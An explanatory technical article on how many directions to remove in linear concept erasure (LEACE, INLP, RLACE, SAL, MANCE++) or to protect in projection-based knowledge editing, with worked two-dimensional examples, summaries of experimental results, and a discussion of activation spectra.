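# Choosing how many directions to remove or protect in concept erasure and representation editing

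## Activations, subspaces and the two numbers to be chosen

Concept erasure and projection-based editing both use linear algebra to alter a trained neural network without retraining it. Each layer of the network computes a list of numbers at each input position. This list is an *activation*, a vector with d coordinates, where d is several thousand in a large language model. Concept erasure deletes part of every activation so that later layers can no longer extract some property of the input, such as the gender of the person a text describes. Projection-based editing changes the network's weights, the stored numbers by which a layer multiplies its input, without changing them along the directions used most for existing knowledge.

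Concept erasure requires choosing how many directions to delete, called the *removal rank*, and weight editing requires choosing how many directions the edit may not touch, called the *protected rank*. Both numbers must be chosen before the method is applied.

One reason to erase a concept is fairness. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen job candidates. When the prompt included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% between racial or gender groups, even though the prompt also warned against bias. They located the directions in the activations that track race and gender and reset each activation to a neutral midpoint along them. The gaps fell below 2.5% in every setting. Erasure can also test what a model relies on. If a model predicts words worse after losing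 the information about parts of speech, it was presumably using that information. People edit models mostly to correct outdated facts, since retraining is expensive. Unlearning, the removal of dangerous or unwanted knowledge, uses both erasure and editing.

### The linear algebra in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two coordinates, and four inputs give the activations (7, 5), (1, −5), (−1, 5) and (−7, −5). The first two inputs are in French and the last two are in German, and the concept is language. The average activation is (0, 0). Each coordinate has variance 25, and the covariance between them is 15. The *activation covariance* is the matrix of these numbers, with rows (25, 15) and (15, 25).

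An *eigenvector* of this matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. Its *eigenvalue* is the amount of stretch, which equals the variance of the activations along that direction. Here the eigenvectors are the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 40 and 10. This list of eigenvalues is the *spectrum*. The first direction accounts for 80% of the total variance.

*Singular value decomposition* (SVD) similarly factors any rectangular matrix M into USVᵀ, where the columns of U and of V are perpendicular unit vectors and S holds non-negative *singular values* in decreasing order. The number of singular values above zero is the *rank* of M, the number of independent directions in it. The matrix whose columns are the four activations has singular values of about 12.6 and 6.3. Dividing their squares by four, the number of inputs, gives 40 and 10 again.

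An *orthogonal projection* deletes directions from an activation. If the r columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, UUᵀx is the part of an activation x that lies in their span, and (I − UUᵀ)x is what remains without it. Applying the projection twice has the same effect as applying it once. If U is the leading eigenvector, which points along the diagonal (1, 1), removing it changes the four activations to (1, −1), (3, −3), (−3, 3) and (−1, 1). This removes four fifths of the variance, but the concept is as readable as before because the French inputs still have a positive first coordinate and the German ones a negative one.

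The *cross-covariance*, which measures how each coordinate varies with the concept label, gives a better direction. With French coded as +1 and German as −1, it is (4, 0), so on average language shows only in the first coordinate. Deleting the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 5) and (0, −5) for French and the same pair for German. Both attempts had a removal rank of one, so the rank means little unless the ordering of the directions is also given.

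That second deletion still changes the activations more than necessary, because the two coordinates are correlated and part of the first can be rebuilt from the second. The map that sends (x₁, x₂) to (0.6x₂, x₂) gives (3, 5) and (−3, −5) for each language. It erases the concept equally well and moves the activations by a mean squared distance of 16, against 25 for the orthogonal version. This map is an *oblique projection*, which means that applying it a second time changes nothing and that it deletes along a direction that is not perpendicular to what it keeps. Nora Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that an oblique projection of this kind makes the smallest mean squared change of any affine map that makes the cross-covariance zero. Their method, also called LEACE, whitens the activations (rescales them so that every direction has equal variance), applies an orthogonal projection,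 and then undoes the rescaling.

### How a probe measures what is left

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained to predict the concept label from activations. If its accuracy on new inputs is no higher than always guessing the most common class would give, there is no evidence that the activations encode the concept linearly. Some studies use AUC instead of accuracy, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. *Residual concept information* is the information about the concept that a probe can still extract after erasure.

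The probe has to be retrained after the erasure, because an old probe can fail even when the information is still there. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried to remove language identity from four open-weight models working on mathematics problems in eleven languages. In three of the models, deleting ten directions at a middle layer reduced the accuracy of a probe trained on unedited activations to between 24% and 36%. Retrained probes stayed above 99.7% at every depth and rank tested.

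A concept may also be encoded in more than one subspace. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, took the directions that a logistic classifier uses to tell gender in BERT, an older language model. A probe could recover as much gender information from those directions as from the full activation, and almost as much from the space outside them. Deleting only the classifier's directions would therefore leave most of the gender information in place, so counting them underestimates how many directions must be removed to erase the concept.

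### The two errors of an eraser

Removing too few directions leaves the concept readable, while removing too many causes *collateral damage*, meaning harm to information or behaviour that the intervention was not supposed to affect. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) clearly show both problems in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*. They used vectors representing whole documents from a Swiss corpus in German, French and Italian, and wanted a search to match documents by content and not by language. They deleted leading eigenvectors of the covariance and measured two things on held-out documents.

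| Directions removed | Probe AUC for language | Matching document among the top ten results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 49.2% |
| 1 | 0.906 | 89.7% |
| 2 | 0.634 | 96.8% |
| 22–23 | 0.600 | 88.2% |

Removing the second direction does much more good than harm. Removing the next twenty lowers the AUC only slightly further and reduces retrieval by almost nine points. But two is not always the right number for three languages or three sources. In this corpus, the two leading eigenvectors happened to contain 99% of the linear language signal. In a different model's embeddings of documents about US Supreme Court cases from three sources, the two leading eigenvectors contained 27% of the source signal, and removing the first left the AUC unchanged at 0.986.

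An eraser can remove too many directions and still leave the concept detectable. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an older eraser, trains a classifier, deletes the directions it uses, and repeats this on what remains. Belrose and colleagues ran twenty rounds of it on BERT to remove 18 part-of-speech classes. INLP cut the rank of the activations by 360, compared with 17 for LEACE, and a classifier still beat the majority guess after INLP.

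The damage matters most when the purpose is to find out what a model uses. *Amnesic probing* tests this by deleting a property and checking whether the model gets worse at its main task. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for grammatical dependency labels in BERT. After 779 INLP projections, accuracy at predicting words fell from 94% to 9%, but the same number of projections in random directions lowered it to 5%, so the drop isn't evidence that the model depends on syntax in particular. With LEACE, 41 projections lowered accuracy to 87%, while 41 random ones left it at 94%, which is some evidence that the model uses syntax.

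### The two errors of an editor

An edit adds a change Δ to a weight matrix W, so the layer's output for an activation x goes from Wx to (W + Δ)x. The editor wants Δ to change the output in a particular way for the activation that represents the new fact, and to leave the output for other activations unchanged. *Leakage* is the change in the layer's outputs for those other activations.

Suppose the four activations above represent the existing knowledge, the layer has a single output, and the new fact requires that output to rise by 1 at the activation (3, −1). With nothing protected, the smallest sufficient change to the weights is (0.3, −0.1), and the mean squared leakage over the four old activations is 1.6. If the editor protects the leading eigenvector, the change must run along (1, −1), so it becomes (0.25, −0.25) and the mean squared leakage falls to 1.25. If the editor protects both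 directions, the weights cannot change, so there is no leakage but the new fact cannot be added.

Protection can even increase leakage. Suppose the new fact sits at (4, 2), close to the protected diagonal. Only a tenth of its squared length lies along the permitted direction, so the same rise in output requires a change three times as long as the unrestricted one. Leakage then rises from 1.85 to 5. If the editor also limits the size of the change, the edit is weak instead. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes such weak edits for facts whose activations have a large component along the densely used directions.

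When the protected rank is too small, successive edits slowly damage a real model's old knowledge. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that the second-moment matrix of the activations (the covariance with the mean left in) usually has no eigenvalue of exactly zero, so no direction is strictly unused. To make room for edits, an editor has to treat the small eigenvalues as zero, and each edit then disturbs the old knowledge a little. Over 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, this leakage kept growing and often exceeded that of an editor with no projection. The text used to estimate the matrix matters as well as the number of directions protected. According to *Moir* (2026), a matrix estimated from factual text alone leaves unprotected the directions that specialised subjects need.

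In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) instead increased the protected rank in AlphaEdit, the best-known projection-based editor. AlphaEdit's default setting protects only a few dozen directions in the Llama 3 layer they examined. Protecting more directions preserved unrelated facts better, but the edits' success rate dropped sharply.

The extreme case comes from knowledge-graph embeddings, simpler models that score facts such as a person's occupation with one vector per entity. In these models, the number of dimensions free for an edit is exactly d minus the rank of the constraints. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with d = 256 in *When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers*. For 15 of the 16 relations with at least 1,000 facts to protect, the constraints took up all 256 dimensions. Only 191 of 11,339 desired corrections (1.7%) were possible without moving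 a protected score. Lai and colleagues also counted how often an edit succeeded without pushing a correct answer out of the top ten. This happened about 23% of the time with no protection, just over 1% with full protection, and 33% to 35% when they protected only the leading constraint directions. They found the best number of directions to protect by trying several values on separate validation cases.

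### Rules of thumb, and what a better rule would need

Most rules in use either choose the rank from the spectrum or set it without reference to the activations. The simplest rule is a fixed rank. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) removes the mean direction and the top K − 1 eigenvectors, where the user tunes K.

A percentage rule adds directions until they account for a set share of the variance, such as 90% or 95%. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) uses 98% of a cross-variance to decide which directions carry a task. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) sets its protected rank by a share of "energy", and so does the editing method in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026). Both energy rules sum the singular values themselves, whereas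 variance is proportional to their squares. In the two-dimensional example, the first direction has 80% of the variance but 67% of the summed singular values, so a 75% threshold selects one direction by variance and two by summed singular values.

A more serious problem with percentages is that the variance a direction explains may not reflect its relevance. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) compares toxic and safe text in a Llama model with 4,096-dimensional activations. The top 50 directions explain only 47% of the variance for toxic text and 40% for safe text, so a 90% rule would retain far more than 50. Yet by the paper's own measure, 28 directions capture 90% of what separates the two kinds of text.

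An absolute cut-off treats every eigenvalue below some fixed value as zero. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) set this value to 0.01 in *AlphaEdit*, and Liu and colleagues use 0.02. These values are meaningful only relative to the scale of the eigenvalues. If all activations grow tenfold, the eigenvalues grow a hundredfold, and a matrix that sums over inputs has larger eigenvalues than one that averages over them.

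The elbow rule is to plot the spectrum and stop where the curve bends from steep to flat. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) uses a formal version that looks for a large ratio between one singular value and the next, checks that the chosen directions are stable when the data are resampled, and imposes a cap. The resampling check improves on judging by eye. But a spectrum that falls smoothly, for instance as a power of the index, has no bend.

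None of these rules includes either of the errors it is supposed to balance. A principled rule would have to start by defining an error to minimize. For an eraser, that might be the advantage of the best retrained probe over a constant guess, plus a penalty for each unit of collateral damage. For an editor, it might be how far the edit falls short, plus a penalty for leakage. The size of the penalty is a value judgement and can't be read from a spectrum. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) acknowledge this in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* when they say that no removal rank is best for every purpose.

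The rule would then need an estimate of that error on inputs outside the sample used to find the directions. LEACE, for example, guarantees *linear guardedness*, meaning that no linear predictor of the concept does better than a constant guess, but only on the data used to fit it. Naowarat and colleagues used separate data for fitting the eraser, training the probe and testing, and found that the probe could still recover some of the concept from a speech model after erasure. Lastly, the rule would need a reason to stop at one direction and not the next, either because the next one would do more harm than good or because the sample is too small to distinguish it from noise.

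## How many directions linear erasure needs in theory

Belrose and colleagues proved exactly how many directions a linear eraser must delete, and the number depends only on the average activation of each class. A concept with k classes needs at most k − 1 directions, so a two-class concept needs one. These numbers are small partly because linear guardedness is a fairly weak requirement.

### What linear guardedness requires

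Let x be an activation and z its label, a vector of k numbers with a 1 for the true class and 0s elsewhere. A linear predictor computes k scores, b + Ax, and a loss function turns the scores and the label into a penalty. *LEACE* defines activations as *linearly guarding* the concept if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their two losses. Squared error and cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises, are both convex.

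Older definitions differed slightly. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) required that no linear classifier be more accurate than always guessing the most common class. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) used cross-entropy and let access to the activations lower the best achievable loss by less than a tolerance ε.

Whether the definition uses accuracy or loss matters. Suppose one coordinate equals 1 for nine French inputs and −9 for a tenth, and equals −1 for nine German inputs and 9 for a tenth. Both averages are zero, so by the theorem below, no logistic regression on this coordinate can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. Yet a classifier that only checks the sign is right 90% of the time. Linear guardedness therefore protects against linear classifiers trained by minimising a convex loss, which include nearly all linear probes, but not against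 every linear rule.

The theorem is that the activations linearly guard the concept if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Suppose first that the means are equal, and take any linear predictor b + Ax, where x is the activation. Because the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss on class i is at least the loss at the average output, b + Aμᵢ, where μᵢ is the mean activation of that class. Since every μᵢ equals the overall mean μ, a constant predictor that always outputs b + Aμ does at least as well as the linear one.

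For the converse, suppose that no linear predictor improves on the best constant one under cross-entropy. The best constant predictor gives each class i a probability equal to its frequency pᵢ. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weights must be zero there, because otherwise a small change in the weights would lower the loss. For class i, that derivative is the average of (pᵢ − zᵢ)x, which equals pᵢ(μ − μᵢ), so μᵢ must equal μ.

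The covariance between an activation and the label zᵢ is pᵢ(μᵢ − μ), which is zero exactly when the mean of class i equals the overall mean. The cross-covariance is therefore zero exactly when all the classes have the same mean.

### From equal means to a number

The cross-covariance matrix Σxz has one column for each of the k classes. An affine eraser sends x to Px + b, which changes the cross-covariance to PΣxz. So the eraser achieves linear guardedness if and only if P sends every column of Σxz to zero. The smallest possible removal rank is therefore the rank of Σxz. The columns, pᵢ(μᵢ − μ), add up to zero because μ is the weighted average of the class means. Any one column follows from the others, so the rank is at most k − 1.

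In the French and German example, the class means are (4, 0) and (−4, 0), so both columns lie along the first coordinate and the rank is one. The rank can be less than k − 1. For example, if the means of five age groups lie on a straight line, one direction is enough for all five.

The number of directions also depends on what the eraser must hide. Hiding a two-valued gender label and a three-valued language label separately takes up to 1 + 2 = 3 directions, but hiding which of the six gender-language combinations an input belongs to takes up to five.

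Hiding a concept within subgroups can require removing even more directions. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies and measured how much more often a classifier recognised the profession of one gender than of the other. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy dropped by two percentage points. When they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158. This can happen because linear guardedness applies to the dataset as a whole. As *Null It Out* points out, gender may be unreadable across all the biographies but still readable among the nurses. A single linear map that equalises the gender means within each of the dataset's 28 professions may have to remove as many as 28 directions.

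All these counts assume that the eraser does not use each input's label, so it must apply the same map to every class. This constraint is why it has to remove k − 1 directions. If it can use the label, it does not need to remove any. It can instead subtract from each activation the difference between its class mean and the overall mean. Belrose and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change that makes the cross-covariance zero.

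In practice, class means are estimated from a finite sample, so they differ slightly even when the labels are random. The estimated cross-covariance therefore nearly always has rank k − 1, and deciding which of its directions reflect real differences between classes is a separate statistical problem.

### The LEACE formula

The theorem determines which directions P must send to zero but leaves open what it does to the rest. LEACE uses this freedom to change the activations as little as possible. Its formula is

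r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the activation covariance, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣxz, the cross-covariance after whitening. If some directions have no variance, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.

In the running example, whitening moves the four activations to the corners of a square. The French activations are at about (1.26, 0.63) and (0.63, −1.26), and the German ones are at about (−0.63, 1.26) and (−1.26, −0.63). The difference between the class means now points along (3, −1). Deleting that direction leaves one French and one German activation at each of two points, (0.32, 0.95) and (−0.32, −0.95). Undoing the whitening moves these points to (3, 5) and (−3, −5), the result given earlier.

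The formula leaves no rank to choose, because the cross-covariance determines the rank of Q. The rank is also the same for every norm that comes from an inner product, including those that weight some coordinates more heavily than others, because the same map minimises the mean squared change under all of them.

### Why INLP keeps finding new directions

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method from *Null It Out*, repeatedly trains a classifier and removes its directions, either until no new classifier does better than always guessing the majority class or for a user-set number of rounds. Each round removes one direction for a two-class concept and up to k for a concept with k classes.

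This takes many rounds because a classifier's weights do not usually point along the difference between the class means. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear regression. The direction to delete is the cross-covariance Σxz, but the regression weights are Σxz multiplied by the inverse of the activation covariance. The two point the same way when the activations are white and generally differ when the coordinates are correlated.

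In the running example, the regression weights point along (5, −3). With these weights, the second coordinate cancels the part of the first that is unrelated to language, so the regression predicts the language perfectly. Deleting that direction projects every activation onto the line through (3, 5). The French activations land at 7.9 and −3.8 on this line, and the German ones at 3.8 and −7.9. The French mean is still higher, so a new regression explains 11% of the variance in the label. A second round deletes this line too, and nothing is left. LEACE projects the activations onto the same line, but along the difference between the means instead of perpendicularly, so the means are equal after one deletion.

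In high dimensions, INLP can continue for many rounds. *Null It Out* tested it on GloVe, an older set of word vectors, using male-associated, female-associated and neutral words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated from female-associated words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. The paper concluded that the gender subspace has "dozens to hundreds" of directions. But three classes have at most two independent differences between their means, so the larger number comes from the way INLP searches and is little evidence of how the vectors encode gender.

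*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) repeated the gender experiments with a single projection along the difference between the two class means. This method, Mean Projection, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of random words less. INLP scored better on WEAT, a test of stereotyped associations between words. But most of INLP's effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer recover gender, which the paper takes as a sign that the extra rounds were not removing subtler forms of bias. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that each projection also shortens the vectors, so that with enough rounds they shrink to zero.

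### Erasers with a rank set in advance

Two other linear erasers require the user to choose the removal rank. RLACE, from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treats erasure as a game in which a predictor minimises its loss and an orthogonal projection of fixed rank maximises it. For linear regression on a single label, the game has a closed-form solution. The projection removes the direction Σxz, which raises the predictor's loss to the variance of the label, the same as for a constant guess. Logistic regression has no such formula, so RLACE searches over a larger, convex set of matrices, whose eigenvalues may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, by alternating gradient steps on the predictor and the matrix.

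RLACE leaves the choice of rank to the user, and a footnote in the paper recommends the smallest rank that maximises the predictor's loss. The later theorem shows that the smallest sufficient rank for linear guardedness is the rank of Σxz, so no search is needed. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors, they ran RLACE and INLP at ranks from 1 to 100. RLACE came close to perfect erasure, but INLP did not. LEACE achieved perfect erasure at rank one and ran about a hundred times faster than RLACE.

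*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL), which computes the singular value decomposition of Σxz and deletes the first n left singular vectors, the directions with the largest covariance with the label. The paper treats n as a free setting, but its experiments involve only two-class concepts and never use more than two directions. When n equals the rank of Σxz, SAL guarantees linear guardedness, and for two classes it is identical to Mean Projection. A smaller n leaves the weakest covariances in place, which amounts to accepting some tolerance ε.

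SAL and LEACE can therefore delete the same number of directions and achieve the same guarantee. SAL's projection, unlike LEACE's, is orthogonal and ignores correlations between the coordinates, so it changes the activations more than necessary.

### Part of speech in BERT, LLaMA and Pythia

The theorem explains why LEACE removed 17 dimensions in the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, since 17 is k − 1 for 18 classes. INLP removed 360, almost half of BERT's 768, over 20 rounds of 18 directions each. The choice of eraser also changed the conclusion about where BERT uses part of speech. Belrose and colleagues applied each eraser to one layer at a time and measured how well BERT then predicted hidden words. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. The LEACE results suggest that BERT's use of part of speech is concentrated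 much later than the INLP results implied.

They then removed part of speech from every layer of seven larger language models, a procedure they call *concept scrubbing*. Erasure at one layer changes the activations at all later layers, so they fitted the erasers in order, passing each layer's scrubbed activations on to the next. The table gives each model's prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The random condition removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. The last column gives the error of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

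| Model | No erasure | Random | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

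LEACE and SAL remove the same number of directions at each layer here, so the difference between their columns comes entirely from how they delete those directions. The SAL results alone would lead a reader to overestimate how much these models depend on part of speech. Removing the minimum number of directions can still do a lot of damage, since three of the four Pythia models predict text worse than the frequency baseline after LEACE.

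Belrose and colleagues take the difference between LEACE and random erasure as strong evidence that language models rely on part of speech. The comparison somewhat favors that conclusion, because deleting n random directions out of d removes on average only n/d of the variance. For 17 directions in a model with several thousand dimensions, that is well under 1%. Directions that separate nouns from verbs may carry far more variance, and deleting a lot of variance may do harm whatever the concept.

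Scrubbing also exposed a practical weakness of oblique projections. Unlike an orthogonal projection, an oblique one can lengthen a vector, and in early runs the activations of some models grew without limit as they passed through the layers. Mixing the LEACE map with the orthogonal projection, just enough to keep the total variance from rising, fixed this, and any such mixture still makes the cross-covariance zero.

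### Continuous concepts

Some concepts, such as age, are quantities rather than classes. LEACE works for these too, but its guarantee for them covers only squared error. If the label is a single number, Σxz has one column and the removal rank is at most one.

This can miss information that a linear probe can use. Suppose equal numbers of people are aged 20, 40 and 60, and one coordinate equals 1 for the youngest and oldest groups and 0 for the middle one. The coordinate has zero covariance with age, so by this standard there is nothing to erase. But a linear probe could use it to predict perfectly whether someone is 40. If the label treats the three ages as classes, the coordinate's class means differ and the removal rank is one.

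The removal rank of a continuous concept depends on how one codes the label. Dividing age into k bands, for example, raises the limit to k − 1. To prevent linear prediction of any function of age, an eraser has to make the mean activation the same at every age. That takes as many directions as the mean moves in as age varies, which is one if it moves along a straight line and more if its path curves.

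### Equal means with different spreads

A nonlinear probe can use any difference between the classes, not only a difference in means. Suppose a coordinate is 3 or −3 equally often for French, and 1 or −1 equally often for German. The class means are equal, so the theoretical removal rank is zero, but a nonlinear probe can still identify the language every time from the coordinate's absolute value. *Null It Out* had already found that, in real vectors, a small neural network could recover gender with 85% accuracy after the 35 rounds of INLP that reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%.

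Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, measured how common this is in 119 settings. Of these, 39 use text and combine 13 language models with three concepts: gender, the safety of a response, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The other 80 use image vectors and pair each of 40 facial attributes with two sets of control attributes. In every setting, they trained a new nonlinear probe after erasure. After LEACE, the probe in the text settings was still about 18 percentage points above the majority guess on average, and it fell to chance in only 5 of the 39.

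They then added a step to address differences in spread. It takes the difference between the two classes' covariance matrices and deletes the two eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues. The full method, MANCE++, then applies a nonlinear eraser. The table shows the probe's average accuracy over the 13 models.

| Concept | Majority guess | After LEACE | After LEACE and the covariance step | After MANCE++ |
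|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |

In most of the models, Avitan and colleagues' results contradict their description of sycophancy as a concept that linear methods already solve. In Mistral 7B, the probe still detected sycophancy with 92% accuracy after LEACE, and its accuracy fell to that of guessing the majority class only after the covariance step. A count based on means gives one direction in this case, but the eraser needed about three. For gender and safety, three directions were not enough.

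In general, a linear eraser cannot make two classes' covariance matrices equal by deleting only a few directions. If D is the difference between the matrices, a linear map P changes it to PDPᵀ, which is zero only if the classes have equal variances and covariances in all the directions that P keeps. If D has p positive and q negative eigenvalues in a d-dimensional space, the largest subspace with this property has d − max(p, q) dimensions, so the eraser must delete at least max(p, q) directions. When D has no zero eigenvalues, that is at least d/2. Avitan and colleagues stop the covariance step at two directions on empirical grounds, without a theorem to justify the number. They regard the later eigenvectors as noise, and deleting more directions did not reduce what the probe could recover and began to harm other concepts.

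The last stage of MANCE++ chooses directions separately for each activation instead of using a fixed set, so the method has no overall removal rank. It trains a nonlinear probe and finds, for each activation, the change that would most affect the probe's prediction. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the nearest unedited activations vary, and keeps only the part of the change that lies in those directions. It takes a small step to reduce the concept signal and repeats this for 60 rounds, retraining the probe every eight. Avitan and colleagues allowed at most a three-point loss in accuracy on a control concept. MANCE++ stayed within that limit in 37 text settings and brought the probe to chance in 32 of them.

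These results probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. Avitan and colleagues chose the best round for each setting by its test score. They also trained the final probe for at most 200 steps with early stopping. A probe that scores exactly the majority rate after so little training may have failed to learn, and a stronger one might recover more information about the concept.

Other nonlinear erasers keep a fixed rank. The method of Saillenfest and Lemberger matches the whole distribution of each class after a projection of chosen rank. It first applies an orthogonal version of LEACE because the matching alone does not force the class means to be equal.

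Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, do not set a number of directions to remove. They aim for full statistical independence, where the erased vector has the same distribution in every class and so gives no probe of any kind an advantage. One neural network, the encoder, turns the activation into an erased vector. Another, the decoder, is trained to rebuild the activation from the erased vector and the concept label. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty for statistical dependence between the erased vector and the label. They prove that if rebuilding is perfect and the dependence is zero, the erased vector retains everything in the activation except the concept.

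The proof assumes that the activation is a one-to-one function of the concept and other content independent of it. This assumption fails for gender and profession, the main test case, because the two are correlated. The guarantee also applies to an ideal solution, not to what training on a finite sample finds. On BERT's vectors for biographies, the method reduced accuracy at predicting gender to about 56%, roughly chance, while keeping profession accuracy at about 74%. The best earlier nonlinear eraser kept profession accuracy at 61% for the same level of erasure, even with access to the profession labels. The user still has to choose a number, but it is now the weight on the dependence penalty rather than the number of directions.

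There may be no general method for erasing a concept against all nonlinear probes without destroying other information. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that this is computationally infeasible without detailed knowledge of how the data arose. They reason that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as extracting it, and that in the worst case the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form.

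### One erased direction does not mean a one-dimensional mechanism

Deleting one direction is always enough to defeat linear probes for a two-class concept, however the model represents it. The removal rank therefore doesn't measure how many dimensions the model itself uses for the concept. Suppose a model records whether an answer is correct in eight coordinates, each one unit higher for correct answers, and later layers use all eight separately. The difference between the class means is then the single vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and deleting that direction makes the means equal.

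In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how the activations of 11 language models encode whether an answer is correct. In the five models where they tried RLACE, erasure reduced detection to an AUC between 0.48 and 0.51. They conclude that the erased direction is necessary for detection, but that the result cannot distinguish a one-dimensional mechanism from an eight-dimensional one. INLP does not settle the number of dimensions either, because accuracy fell gradually, with the largest drop at the first direction, as one would expect whether the mechanism had one dimension or several.

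Cho and colleagues estimated the size of the mechanism with distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace of a chosen dimension and swaps the part of the activation inside it between a correct and an incorrect answer. If the subspace contains the mechanism, the swap should flip the prediction of which answer is correct. They tried dimensions from 1 to 32 on five models and got the best results with one to five. They take this to mean that the mechanism has at most five dimensions in the one layer they tested in each model. The data support this limit only loosely, because the scores change slowly with dimension. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUC was 0.944 at three dimensions and 0.935 at 32.

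## What activation spectra look like and how sampling noise distorts them

Many rules of thumb choose the rank from the spectrum of the activation covariance, although linear guardedness depends only on the class means. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly show the eigenvalues declining smoothly. The rules would work best if there were a clear boundary between large eigenvalues for the directions a model uses and tiny ones for the rest.

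### Power laws and their exponents

In many of these measurements, the spectrum is close to a *power law*, in which the kth eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k^α. The spectrum falls more steeply when the exponent α is larger. The hundredth eigenvalue is a hundredth of the first when α = 1 and a ten-thousandth when α = 2.

The exponent depends on where in the model it is measured. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between input positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to the *residual stream*, the vector passed from layer to layer. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, measured the hidden units inside the feed-forward block of small LLaMA-style models and reported exponents of about 1.1 to 1.3. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*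 (2026) fitted activation covariances at different layers before and after training. The exponent rose with depth and fell during training, and in trained models it was often below 1.

The exponent also depends on how a model was trained. *Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026) fitted the hidden-state spectra of models with up to 3.57 billion parameters, using only a window of ranks such as 100 to 200 or 400 to 800. The exponents it plots from early in training lie roughly between 0.6 and 1. Models trained with different batch sizes had different spectra even at the same loss. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found power laws in the last layer of OLMo-2 and Pythia models, at the last position of each text. During pretraining, the number of directions in substantial use collapsed, then grew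 two- to threefold, then shrank again.

Two papers give theoretical reasons to expect a power law. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*, start from the power law in word frequencies. If the vectors for different words are nearly perpendicular, each frequent word contributes an eigenvalue proportional to its frequency. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, prove that a random layer with a polynomial nonlinearity preserves the exponent, apart from logarithmic factors, if the input is Gaussian and its exponent is above 1. They measured trained networks only on images, where the exponent rose from 1.35 at the input to between 1.40 and 1.53 at the last layer.

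### Effective rank

*Effective rank* summarizes a spectrum as a single number of directions. It is the exponential of the entropy −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where the shares p₁, p₂, and so on are the spectrum's values divided by their sum. If m values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is m. Some studies use the eigenvalues of the covariance and others use the singular values of the activation matrix, and in a large model the two results can differ greatly. In the two-dimensional example, the eigenvalues 40 and 10 give 1.65, and the singular values give 1.89.

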